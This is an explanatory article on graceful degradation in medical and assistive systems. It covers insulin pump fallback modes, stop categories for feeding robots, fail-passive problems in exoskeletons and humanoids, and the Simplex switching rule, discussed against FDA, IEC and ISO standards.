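# Graceful degradation of medical and assistive AI: what should happen when a system that vulnerable people rely on is disabled

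## What happens when a system people depend on is disabled

Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps, with the most important function lost last. The idea comes from engineering, and much of the writing on it concerns computers, aircraft and cars. It matters especially in medicine and assistive technology, because some people need an automated system to breathe, to dose a drug, to cross a road or to read a label, and any such system will at some point stop working. A relied-on system is an automated medical or assistive system whose loss would harm its user or leave the user unable to do something essential. Its designers have to decide, long before anyone depends on it, what it should do in the hours after a failure.

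### A sensor that fails at night

In a hypothetical case, a woman with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, lives alone. A sensor under her skin measures her glucose every few minutes, and a pump at her waist raises or lowers her insulin in response. The pump is called a closed-loop device because it adjusts treatment automatically from a bodily measurement. At two in the morning, the sensor stops sending readings. The pump can no longer calculate a dose, so it sounds an alarm and switches to a steady rate of insulin that she and her doctor set in advance. She sleeps through the alarm, wakes unharmed at half past six, reads the pump's message and fits a new sensor.

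The steady rate is a fallback mode, the state a device enters when a detected fault stops its normal automatic operation. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, uses nearly the same definition in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). Because the fault must be detected, a fallback mode doesn't protect against silent failures, in which the system keeps giving outputs and raises no alarm. If the sensor had kept falsely reporting a safe glucose level, the pump would have detected no fault and kept dosing on the bad readings.

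Time to harm is the interval between loss of function and serious injury if nobody acts. Handover is the whole transfer of control from system to person, from the alarm to effective human action. Hers took four and a half hours. Where safety depends on a person stepping in, the arithmetic is simple:

time from failure to alarm + handover time < time to harm

The steady rate of insulin helped by increasing the right-hand side. A silent failure makes the left-hand side much larger, because the first term lasts until somebody notices symptoms. If she had woken at once but found that her spare sensor came from the same faulty batch, that would have been a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the main system and its backup.

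A safe state is a condition of the device and its user together in which no unacceptable harm occurs for a stated time. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) reviewed the automotive literature and found that most definitions leave out the user and describe only the condition of the system or one of its parts. That is nearly adequate for a car, which is usually no longer dangerous once it has stopped on the hard shoulder, but a patient who depends on a ventilator is in immediate danger when it stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that an immediate stop can also be unsafe for a robot supporting a person, and lists stable support, safe unloading and transfer to a human among the alternatives. The definition needs a stated time because a condition can be safe for only a limited period. For example, a steady rate of insulin may be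 safe overnight but unsafe during a fever or after a large meal.

A fail-safe device enters a safe state when a fault occurs, usually by stopping, while a fail-operational device keeps its main function running. Writers disagree about how much a device must still be able to do after a fault to count as fail-operational. The *Taxonomy* found that some publications require only a core function, maintained long enough to reach a defined state, while others require full functionality. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) takes the strict view and allows no loss of performance.

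The woman's pump doesn't fit neatly under either label. It stopped adjusting her insulin automatically but kept delivering it. This is graceful degradation as *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) defines it, in which a system stops its less important applications to keep the more important ones running. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a degraded mode needs an explicit boundary on what it can do, and that nobody should treat it as normal operation at lower quality. The message on the pump's screen therefore has to make clear that the pump has stopped reacting to her glucose.

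### Single-fault safety and essential performance

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general safety standard for electrical medical devices, *Medical electrical equipment* (2005). Under this standard, a device is single fault safe if it stays free of unacceptable risk throughout its expected service life when any one protective measure is defective or any one abnormal condition is present. Designers do not have to account for every combination of faults, because two independent faults rarely occur at once.

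IEC accepts that two faults will rarely coincide only if the first one triggers a protective device such as a fuse, gives the operator an unmistakable signal, or is found by scheduled inspections that are frequent enough. The longer the first fault goes unnoticed, the more likely a second becomes. Suppose a backup battery fails on average once in ten years. If someone repairs a fault in the main supply within a day, the chance that the battery fails during that day is about 1 in 3,650. If the first fault goes unnoticed for a year, the chance is about 1 in 10. Faults in backups are likely to go unnoticed because nobody uses backups on ordinary days.

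Two further rules make the standard stricter than its name suggests. When one fault causes another, the pair counts as one, so the device must survive a short circuit that burns out both the main board and the backup beside it. A fault that nobody can detect counts as part of normal conditions, so the device must be safe with that fault already present and a new one added. This second rule protects against silent failure only if the maker has thought of the undetectable fault. The standard is also designed for faults that happen by chance, whereas a saboteur can cause two at once.

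Under the 2005 test, a function is part of a device's essential performance if its loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk. *Essential Performance in Medical Devices*, from the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, quotes the narrower amended wording, which covers only clinical functions and only loss or degradation beyond limits the manufacturer has specified. The IEC's examples include the correct dose from a syringe pump and, less obviously, the correct working of an alarm in intensive care. For the woman with the pump, insulin delivery is plainly essential and last week's glucose chart is not. A manufacturer could argue either way about automatic adjustment.

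IEC's *Interpretation Sheet 1* (2021) clarified that essential performance must also hold after a single fault, but that its limits may differ between normal and fault conditions. This difference in limits gives graceful degradation a formal basis. A manufacturer can promise tight glucose control in normal operation and a wider range after a fault, provided that the wider range still keeps the risk acceptable. The weakness is that the standard lets the manufacturer judge what is acceptable under its own policy, and the person who relies on the pump has no part in that judgment.

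### Five causes of disablement

To the user, a system that stops working looks the same whatever the cause. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats* defines a service failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, either because the system breaks its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. The second case covers a device that works exactly as designed until its maker turns off a server that its designers assumed would be available.

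The cause matters to anyone planning a fallback, however, because it determines how much warning people get, how long the outage lasts and whether the backup fails too.

| Cause | Warning | Duration | Does the backup go too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of power, network or a remote server | Usually none, though storms come with forecasts | Minutes to days | Yes, if it draws on the same supply |
| Damage: wear, a fall, water, a bad part | Sometimes, as drift, noise or a weak battery | Until repair or replacement | Seldom, unless the two share a part or a batch |
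| Sabotage | None, and the attacker may fake normal readings | Until someone finds and closes the way in | Often, since an attacker can aim at both |
| Deliberate switch-off, for instance after a safety defect | As much as the people deciding choose to give | Until they reverse the decision | Yes, if they control both |
| Withdrawal: the maker ends the product for good or goes bankrupt | Months, or none in a sudden insolvency | Permanent | Spares, supplies and support go with it |

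Some events fit more than one row. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider hazards that include parts drifting out of specification, lost communication between components, cyberattacks, and changes that outside companies make to components they supply. This last hazard deserves more attention than it tends to get. If a phone update breaks the link to an insulin pump, every user with that phone may lose the link in the same week, even though there was no attack and no part wore out.

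A backup designed for one kind of failure can be useless against another. *The HEV Ventilator* describes a breathing machine with a reserve power supply that takes over automatically when the mains fail, and alarms for loss of power or gas. The reserve supply is a good solution for a power cut, but it would not help if the control software had a fault or the supplier had stopped making the filters. Unlike a power cut, the withdrawal of a system may come with plenty of warning, but it is permanent, so a backup mode that is safe for one night is of little use.

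### What makes a user vulnerable

How vulnerable a person is depends more on their situation when the system stops than on their diagnosis. Four factors make that situation worse.

Disabling a system is more dangerous when harm can follow quickly. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* describes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) classes for medical alarms. Harm is "immediate" if it can develop before there is usually time to correct the problem manually, "prompt" if there is usually enough time, and "delayed" if there is longer still. The classes depend on whether somebody can act in time rather than on a set number of minutes, so a failure that leaves enough time with a nurse in the room may not leave enough for someone who lives alone.

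Some users also have no way to check a system's output. *Position* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers AI aids for blind people. If a system describes a crosswalk as clear, a blind user has no immediate way to confirm this before stepping out. A misread medicine label is the same sort of error. The paper collects 778 assistance tasks from 417 publications, and about a third of the tasks concern mobility and safety. It argues that developers mostly build such aids assuming that users can see the result and tolerate a few mistakes. The count reflects what researchers have worked on and is weak evidence of how often people are harmed, but the argument about checking does not depend on it.

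Some people also cannot respond on their own when a system is disabled. Much of single-fault safety depends on an operator who notices a signal and acts on it, and the IEC recognises that at home the operator may be the patient or a lay helper. A four-year-old, or someone who is asleep or paralysed, cannot do this. Even a capable adult sometimes cannot, because low blood glucose impairs the judgment needed to correct it.

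Finally, the harm depends on whether the person has a substitute. If a blind person's camera aid fails during a walk, they lose convenience and some safety, but they can still use a white cane if they carry one. A person on a ventilator who has no second machine, and nobody to squeeze a hand-operated bag, immediately loses all breathing support.

How well a person can cope varies with time and place. The woman with the pump is in a weak position at two in the morning but a fairly strong one at noon, when she has a finger-prick meter in her bag and colleagues nearby. The FDA likewise warns that safe mitigations differ between patient groups, places of use and clinical routines, so a fallback that is safe in a hospital may not be safe at home. The hardest case to place is someone who relies on a companion chatbot to get through bad days, because nobody can state the time to harm with any confidence.

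### Which systems use machine learning

Many of the best-documented systems that people depend on do not learn from data. The FDA's list of closed-loop devices includes anaesthesia machines that respond to exhaled gas, ventilators that respond to blood oxygen, drug infusions that respond to blood pressure, and insulin systems. All of these can run on formulas from control engineering, as most commercial insulin systems have. The guidance contains no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the FDA asks makers who use it to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

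Other systems rely mainly on machine learning, including apps that describe a scene to a blind user, companion chatbots and, increasingly, robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, survey robots that perceive and act through learned models, and list monitoring, recovery and human takeover among the mechanisms that keep them safe.

Most of the lessons from simpler devices apply to learned systems too, because time to harm and common-cause failure depend on the user's body and on shared supplies, whatever the software. But failures of learned systems can be harder to detect. A pump can detect that a dead glucose sensor has stopped sending readings, whereas a learned model that misjudges a street can, as Hu and colleagues point out, turn the error into fluent instructions. Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*,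 similarly notes that an AI system that fails silently in a hospital may go on influencing decisions long after it has stopped being reliable. Many learned systems also run on the maker's servers, so one outage or business decision can affect all their users.

### Four designs, and a doubt about reliance

Car engineers sort fallbacks by where the vehicle ends up. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists standstill, restricted driving, and full performance on duplicate systems. For medical and assistive devices it makes sense to add handover as a design of its own, which gives four:

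- The device stops and raises an alarm, because a wrong action would be worse than none.
- It steps down to a simpler automatic mode, as the woman's pump did.
- It hands control to a person, who may be the user, a relative or a clinician.
- It keeps its main function running on duplicate parts or reserve power.

All four designs carry risk, including stopping, which is the simplest but not a neutral default. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) observes that a fail-safe manoeuvre can cause a collision, and that the logic for switching between redundant systems adds new ways to fail.

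Another view is that people should keep their skills, spares and older tools, and avoid becoming dependent on any machine whose loss they could not manage. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a navigation app, but it doesn't help someone who cannot breathe unaided, for whom only the choice among the four designs matters.

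## The case for stopping and raising an alarm

To stop and raise an alarm after a fault, a device needs only a working switch that cuts the power to its motors, and a buzzer. If a feeding robot's camera fails, or the learned model that steers its arm makes a bad mistake, the switch still works because it doesn't depend on either. It acts within a fraction of a second, and nobody has to work out what went wrong first.

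Engineers can also calculate how reliable the switch is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a reference design from Siemens, the engineering company where Ding, Cui and colleagues work. Pressing an emergency-stop button signals a safety controller, which opens two monitored contactors (heavy-duty switches) in the motor supply. The calculated rate of dangerous failures for the two contactors is about 1.45 per billion hours, or one in roughly 79,000 years of continuous use. For the whole chain from the button onwards, it is one in about 15,500 years. These figures are calculated from component data rather than observed over such long periods, but the method is established and the design reaches the highest grade for machine safety functions.

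Stopping and raising an alarm suits people who can do without the function for a while. If a feeding robot stops halfway through lunch, the user is hungry and annoyed, but a carer probably has hours to respond. This approach is useless for a ventilator or anything else that replaces a vital function.

### Three ways to stop a feeding robot

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The equipment maker Schneider Electric summarises them, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes their effect on a robot arm. The right-hand column below applies the categories to an arm bringing a spoon to someone's mouth.

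| Category | What the machine does | Effect on the person being fed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses motor power at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the spoon may swing off its path. The arm then stays put, perhaps with the spoon between the user's teeth. |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then loses power | The spoon stays on its path but travels slightly further along it, possibly into the mouth. The arm then stays put. |
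| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps power | The spoon stays on its path, and the arm can back away afterwards if its controller still works. |

An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1 and override every other function, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL. The stop that would let the arm retreat therefore cannot serve as the emergency stop, which matters for someone who cannot push the arm aside. Category 1 is gentler than category 0, but it relies on the controller to brake, so it is a poor choice when the controller has failed.

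*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a feeding robot that can be stopped in three ways. A button on the robot cuts power to the motors. While the arm is moving, a click anywhere in the user's browser window sends a stop command through the software. A monitor also stops the arm and returns it to its starting position when it detects an anomaly. Only the button on the robot would still work if the software crashed, and some people who need feeding could not press it. During the study, the researchers adjusted the monitor to avoid false alarms because an experimenter was always standing by to stop the robot. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well the monitor would protect someone eating alone.

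### A spoon that breaks and a robot that lets go

A mechanical fail-safe can work even if the controller has failed and nobody presses a button. In *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025) made a 3D-printed holder for an IKEA spoon that snaps when the robot hits the user too hard. The holder had to survive ordinary eating, so they measured the force needed to scoop uncooked black beans and applied a safety factor of 2.5, which gave a minimum strength of 25 newtons. They wanted it to break at 65 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6.6 kg object. That is the maximum force on the face allowed by ISO 15066, an industrial specification for robots that work alongside people.

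The team simulated the stresses in an L-shaped holder and a U-shaped holder with a slot cut into it. The L shape's weakest point depended on which end they fixed, while the U shape's was always at the slot. They chose the U shape and printed it with the layers of plastic parallel to the intended break, so it broke cleanly and left smooth edges.

To find the breaking force, they fixed the holders to a weighted basket on a rail and dropped it onto a force sensor. They raised the drop height in 1 cm steps until a holder broke, then narrowed the range in 0.2 cm steps with three trials at each height.

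| Slot depth | Wall loops (printed outlines that make up the wall) | Breaking force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 6 | 75.6 N |
| 1 mm | 3 | 65.0 N |
| 2 mm | 6 | 53.1 N |
| 2 mm | 3 | 45.0 N |

A deeper slot weakens the holder and more wall loops strengthen it, although one sentence in the paper reverses this. Chang and colleagues chose the 1 mm slot with three loops because its measured breaking force, 65.0 newtons, matched the target exactly. But two of the three holders tested at the critical height broke, and the figure is a single reading from the one that survived. They acknowledge that the true breaking force is slightly higher. If 65 newtons is the most a face should take, the holder should break somewhat below that. The 2 mm slot with six loops would leave a margin and still have twice the required minimum strength.

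The experiment involved no robot arm, no users and no impacts at an angle. It also tested only sudden blows, although the paper lists slow pressing as another way for a feeding robot to apply too much force. Once the holder breaks, the loose spoon may be in the mouth of someone who can't lift a hand to remove it.

The 65-newton limit comes from a specification for factory robots, which ISO has since merged into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots (*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the US standards institute ANSI, lists aids for physically impaired people among the uses outside the standard's scope, though the standard's principles may still help. A limit for a worker's face is a doubtful guide to how much force a frail person's palate can take, and Chang and colleagues suggest setting the force to suit each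 user.

*Robotic Trail Maker Platform for Rehabilitation in Neurological Conditions* (Annamraju, Nisar and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, used in a small tabletop robot for people recovering from strokes and similar conditions. The patient uses a stylus to trace a trail shown on a screen, while the robot gently pulls the hand back towards the line. The joints normally move at about 15 cm per second. If they exceed 40 cm per second, or the robot pushes with more than about 2 newtons, the software disables all the motors. Eleven patients and ten healthy people used the robot under therapists' supervision.

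This protection runs in software, so a crash could disable it along with the controller. The stronger safeguards are physical. The robot can exert at most 3.3 newtons and isn't strapped to the patient's arm, so the patient and robot can separate without harm. At worst, a shutdown ends an exercise early.

### When cutting the power drops the person

In all these examples the user is sitting in a chair that doesn't depend on the robot. Stopping is more dangerous when the machine is holding the person up, a hazard that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also raised. If a powered exoskeleton loses power while someone with paralysed legs is walking in it, its knees may fold, or lock and topple the wearer. If only the motor of a patient lift is holding up the sling, cutting the power during a transfer drops the patient.

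The lift has a mechanical brake that engages by itself when the power fails. The patient then hangs there until somebody lowers them, which is unpleasant but survivable for a while. Brakes can't protect the exoskeleton's wearer in the same way, because someone in mid-step is off balance and will fall even if every joint is locked.

Ding and colleagues call the equivalent problem in humanoid robots the fail-passive gap. Machine safety standards assume that a machine is fail-passive, or safe once its power is off. A two-legged robot is safe only while its controller keeps it balanced, so its safety depends on software that can fail.

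To find where certification fails, researchers set up certified safety equipment around a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless command to stop. Established methods can assess everything up to that command. Two contactors would then cut the power in an ordinary machine, but the humanoid instead uses a commercial computer and a proprietary balancing program, for which there is no established failure rate.

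The humanoid also stops slowly. Detecting a person and sending the stop command takes about a tenth of a second, and the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, assuming a normal wireless delay. With the longest delay the system tolerates, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. At 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed used in the relevant standard, a person covers about two metres in that time.

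The researchers also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. It came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This result is encouraging, but twelve successes in twelve trials are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete system could be certified.

Stopping faster can be less safe for such a robot, because it can fall over if it brakes too hard. If one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first. The IEC's stop categories also don't fit it well. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare its stop to category 1, but a robot that needs power to stay standing looks more like category 2, which the IEC doesn't allow for an emergency stop.

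### Predicting whether a stop will work

If a robot can stop safely from some positions but not from others, it could keep checking its own position and stop before it reaches a bad one. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for the same model of humanoid. They define the value of a state x, which covers the robot's posture and movement, as

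V(x) is the probability that a stop triggered in state x ends in a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, forbidden collision or overextended joint.

The state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least some chosen threshold. Calculating V exactly is impractical for a robot with 29 joints, so the team estimated it by simulation. They took states from runs in which the robot picked up an object, carried it and put it down. They simulated a stop from each state and trained the network on whether the stop ended well. They then collected more data where the network made the most mistakes. This method needed about 40% fewer examples than uniform sampling to reach nearly the same accuracy.

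The tests below used several versions of the network, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, final version | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, high floor friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Five new runs of the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

On the real robot's runs, the monitor missed about 6% of the states from which a stop would fail and raised a false alarm in 30% of the safe ones. These results still depend on the simulator, because the labels came from simulated stops that began in the recorded states. The drop in accuracy at high friction is worrying for use at home. When the floor grips too well, an abrupt stop tips the robot over the edge of its feet, and the network had not learned to predict this.

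Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor that recognises more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the second of four grades of industrial safety integrity. This is unconvincing, because the grades concern dangerous failures of a whole safety function, including its hardware, and the 99% measures correct predictions in a simulator. Ding and colleagues, whose team includes three of the same researchers, wrote later in 2026 that such a monitor can reduce the risk but cannot by itself support certification.

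### From humanoids to exoskeletons and lifts

The central finding on humanoids applies directly to a walking exoskeleton, since both need working control to stay upright, but the measurements apply much less well. A factory can allow for a slow stop by moving the light curtain further from the robot, whereas an exoskeleton is attached to its wearer, so there is no distance to increase. A simulator would also have to model the wearer's weight, muscle spasms and intentions before anyone could use it to train a monitor.

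The failures differ too. In the task that Sun and colleagues studied, an unsafe stop usually meant that the robot's upper body hit something while its legs were still, so we can learn little from their percentages about falls while walking, which are the main danger for someone in an exoskeleton. A false alarm would also be more harmful in an exoskeleton, which might halt in the middle of a road, than in a humanoid, where a needless halt wastes some factory time.

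Even a successful stop gives an exoskeleton wearer only limited safety. A humanoid can stand still until its battery runs low, but a person with paralysed legs eventually needs to sit down. A supported seat may be a better final position for an exoskeleton, but the humanoid experiments did not test moving into one.

Many assistive robots don't have this problem. For example, switching off a powered walking frame may be safe if the frame stays stable with its motors off and the user can let go of it.

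### What the care-robot standard asks

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers robots that fetch things, carry people or physically assist them, including exoskeletons, if they are not medical devices. ISO confirmed it in 2020, and it is still the current edition. It requires designers to make the robot inherently safe first, then add protective measures, and finally inform users about the remaining risks. ISO reasons that built-in features are likely to keep working, while safeguards can fail and users may not follow instructions; by this logic, a spoon holder designed to snap is better than a monitor that predicts collisions.

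The standard defines a protective stop as one that allows "an orderly cessation of motion", which is closer to a controlled stop than to a sudden power cut. Its definition of a safe state requires only that the robot present no impending hazard and, like most of the automotive definitions, does not mention the user. A motionless exoskeleton could meet this definition while its wearer was stuck in the middle of a room. ISO also acknowledged in 2014 that there were no comprehensive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts, which helps explain why Chang and colleagues used an industrial figure.

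ISO says a second edition is in the approval phase. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a separate chapter on wearable robots, which includes a clause on the hazards of losing power or shutting down. That clause has a subsection on inherently safe design but none on added safeguards. The draft also drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them.

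Both editions exclude medical devices, so an exoskeleton sold as a medical device for someone with paralysed legs falls under the medical rules on single-fault safety and essential performance. Keeping the wearer upright would almost certainly count as essential performance. The exoskeleton would then have to keep the wearer upright after a single fault, which it cannot do if its power is cut in mid-step.

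## The case for switching to a simpler automatic mode

A device that cannot safely stop may still be able to do something simpler, as the insulin pump in the opening example did when its sensor failed. Switching to a simpler mode protects people who are asleep, alone or too ill to respond, and it needs fewer working parts than normal operation. But the simpler mode has to suit the person's condition at that moment, and the device may have just lost the sensor that measures that condition.

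### What regulators ask of a fallback mode

A closed-loop device has three parts. A sensor measures something in the body, an algorithm compares the reading with a target and calculates a change in treatment, and an actuator, such as a pump or a gas valve, delivers it. The patient's body responds to the treatment, and the sensor measures the response, which completes the loop. If the sensor or the algorithm fails, the actuator can still run at a preset level, which engineers call open-loop delivery. A simpler mode doesn't help if the actuator fails, because every mode needs it.

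In its nonbinding 2023 guidance on these devices, the FDA recommends that they detect unsafe conditions, for example by monitoring the sensor for faults and gradual drift and checking that the actuator delivers what the algorithm ordered. When a device cannot resolve a problem, such as a disconnected sensor, it can alert the user and keep delivering the drug at a predetermined level. The alert should explain why the mode changed, and the screen should show how much drug the patient has already had. The FDA refers makers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop medical controllers, for details of fallback modes, alarms and logs.

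The FDA also suggests hard limits on what the device can deliver. A maker can cap the dose, how fast it changes, and the running total, including any drug that the body has not yet responded to. For example, a machine that controls both oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the share in ordinary air. These limits hold whatever the algorithm calculates, so they still protect the patient when the algorithm is wrong and nobody has noticed.

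The device should log every change of mode and all user inputs so that investigators can find the cause of an injury. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, the algorithm might give a full dose on top of an unrecorded one.

A closed loop can also hide that a patient is getting worse. If someone is bleeding internally, a device that controls blood pressure may keep raising the drug dose to hold the pressure steady, so the pressure alarm never sounds. If the device then drops to a preset dose, the patient's pressure may collapse. The FDA therefore recommends that devices display the dose as well as the variable they control, with alarms where necessary.

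The guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks anyone submitting a learned algorithm to describe the model, its training, and how well the patients in the training data represent the intended patients. The lack of specific recommendations is less serious for fallback modes than for normal operation, because a maker can pair a learned algorithm with a fallback that involves no learning.

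### Five insulin systems without a sensor

Makers of insulin systems have applied this idea in different ways. In July 2026, ADCES, the US association of diabetes educators, compared five of these systems. Every five minutes, each system normally adjusts the user's basal insulin, the background supply that the body needs all day. Boluses are extra doses for meals or to bring down high glucose.

| System | What triggers the step-down | What the pump then delivers | When automation returns |
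|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Lost sensor data, doubts about the sensor's accuracy, or insulin delivery at its upper or lower limit | A steady rate set by the algorithm, then the user's programmed rates if a countdown ends without a fingerstick reading | After a drop to programmed rates, only once the user enters a fingerstick reading |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | 20 minutes without sensor data | The user's programmed rates | Automatically, with the sensor data |
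| Omnipod 5 | 20 minutes without sensor data, or an alarm after a long pause in insulin | A steady rate set by the algorithm | Automatically with the data, or when the user clears the alarm |
| twiist | More than 15 minutes without sensor data | The user's programmed rates, within 30 minutes | Automatically, with the sensor data |
| iLet | Lost contact with the sensor | Automatic doses based on fingerstick readings that the user types in, for up to 72 hours, then nothing | When the sensor reconnects |

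In the first four systems, the pump no longer reduces insulin when glucose falls. This is the most dangerous loss at night, because a steady rate that is slightly too high can lower a sleeping person's glucose for hours. The pump also stops correcting high glucose automatically, which usually does harm more slowly.

The makers also disagree about where the steady rate should come from. The 780G and the Omnipod 5 calculate it from the user's recent total daily insulin, so it follows changes in the user's needs. The t:slim and the twiist use rates that the user has programmed. These rates also feed into normal automatic operation, so a bad error in them may show up on an ordinary day. The 780G also has programmed rates, but its automation ignores them, so normal operation doesn't test them and they may be years out of date when the pump finally uses them.

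### A weekend without a sensor

Suppose a user's sensor fails on Friday at 22:00 and she has no spare. Her new sensor starts working on Tuesday at 10:00, 84 hours later. She has a fingerstick meter and plenty of insulin.

If she uses a t:slim or a Mobi, the pump switches to her programmed rates at 22:20. A twiist does the same by about 22:45. All three can run this way until Tuesday, while she enters her meals and decides on any corrections herself. Automation then restarts on its own. An Omnipod 5 also switches to a simpler automatic mode at 22:20, but it uses its own calculated rate and never switches to manual mode, however long the sensor is missing.

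The 780G first delivers insulin at a rate it has calculated and prompts her for a fingerstick reading. If she sleeps through the countdown, the pump switches to her programmed rates. She still gets insulin all weekend, but on Tuesday she has to enter a reading before automation resumes. If she forgets, she may assume the pump is adjusting her insulin when it isn't.

The iLet gives her the most help at first. As long as she keeps typing in readings, it calculates all her doses, including those for meals. But at 22:00 on Monday it reaches its 72-hour limit and stops delivering insulin. Unless she injects insulin herself, she will then go twelve hours without any, long enough for someone with type 1 diabetes to become dangerously ill. The iLet displays her recent daily totals to help her work out the doses, and ADCES calls a backup plan for longer interruptions "vital".

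The iLet has this gap because its user enters only a body weight and the algorithm learns everything else. This makes the pump easy to use but leaves no programmed rates to fall back on. The maker could have let the pump continue at the last basal rate it learned. That rate becomes less reliable each day, and a full stop at least pushes the user towards injections and a call to the clinic. But giving no insulin is certainly wrong. A reduced basal rate might also be wrong, but with a persistent alarm it would probably be safer than a full stop, especially if the user is asleep when the pump reaches the limit.

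Degradation can therefore be graceful for three days and then become abrupt. Users know from the 72-hour limit how long the backup is safe, but the designer also has to decide what happens after that. A sensor shortage makes this decision more urgent, because a defective batch could leave thousands of users without replacements in the same week.

### Two controllers and a switching rule

The Simplex architecture is a general software design for switching to a simpler mode. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) sets out its principle. An advanced controller, too complicated for anyone to verify fully, runs in normal conditions. A simple controller performs worse, but engineers can establish that it is reliable. A third component checks whether the system is still safe and selects which controller runs. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the result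 as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the advanced one.

The rival approach is to write several different versions of the complex program and let them vote. Sha questioned the common belief that this kind of diversity makes software robust. The standard formula for reliability, which also appears in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, helps to show why:

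R(t) = e^(−λt)

R(t) is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, and λ is its failure rate. For illustration, we assume that λ is proportional to the program's complexity and inversely proportional to the effort spent checking it.

| How the team spends its checking budget | λt | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| All on one complex program | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| A third on each of three complex versions, which then vote | 0.3 each | 83.3% for the majority |
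| Half on a simple controller with a tenth of the complexity | 0.02 | 98.0% for the simple controller |

The vote does worse than the single program because each version gets less checking. This is true even though the calculation favors the vote by assuming that the versions fail independently, when programmers often make the same mistakes. With other numbers the vote could do better, but the simple controller has a large advantage whenever it is much simpler. However, the whole system benefits only if the switch works too.

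The switching rule needs some notation. Let x be the state of the device and the patient, S the set of safe states, and K the set of recoverable states. A state belongs to K if the simple controller could take over immediately and keep the system inside S for as long as necessary. When the advanced controller proposes an action a, let F(x, a) be the set of all states that might occur before the next check, allowing for errors and disturbances. The rule is then:

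Carry out a if F(x, a) ⊆ K. Otherwise, carry out the simple controller's action.

If the system starts in K, it stays there, because either the advanced controller's proposed action leads only to recoverable states or the simple controller takes over from a state it can manage. This holds however the advanced controller works, so that controller could be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

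K is smaller than S, because some states are still safe but already too late to rescue. A simplified insulin example shows the difference. Assume that the preset basal rate holds glucose exactly steady, that each extra unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 40 mg/dL, and that anything below 70 mg/dL is unsafe. If G is the current glucose level and I is the extra insulin still working in the body, a state is recoverable when:

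G − 40 × I ≥ 70

The user's glucose is 150 and 1.2 extra units are still working, so she is heading for 150 − 40 × 1.2 = 102, which is fine. The advanced controller now proposes another full unit. That would take her to 150 − 40 × 2.2 = 62, so the rule rejects it. Half a unit would take her to 82, so the rule accepts that. A cruder rule that switched only once her glucose fell below 70 would have allowed the full unit. By the time it switched, no controller could remove the insulin from her body. This is why the FDA's suggested limits count drug that has not yet taken effect.

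The rule should also allow for sensor error. If readings can be 15 mg/dL too high, her true glucose may be only 135, and half a unit could lower it to 67. The largest dose the rule would then allow, in steps of 0.1 units, is 0.4 units. Greater uncertainty makes the system more cautious and its treatment less effective.

K is much harder to calculate for real patients because it depends on meals, exercise, illness and differences between people's bodies. Sun and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their stopping monitor for a humanoid robot. The insulin pumps in the ADCES comparison mostly use a simpler trigger and step down when readings stop arriving. That trigger is easy to build and test, but it cannot detect a false reading that arrives on time.

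### Failures that raise no alarm

Some outputs are easy to check before anyone relies on them. A program can confirm in one pass that a list is in the right order, so if a fast sorting program makes a mistake, a slower, proven one can redo the job. An insulin dose can't be checked this way because it takes effect gradually after it has entered the body. Both the pump and the switching rule depend on the sensor. If the sensor in the example above read 150 mg/dL when the true level was 90, the rule would still approve 0.4 units, and the user's glucose would fall toward 26 mg/dL, which can cause seizures and unconsciousness.

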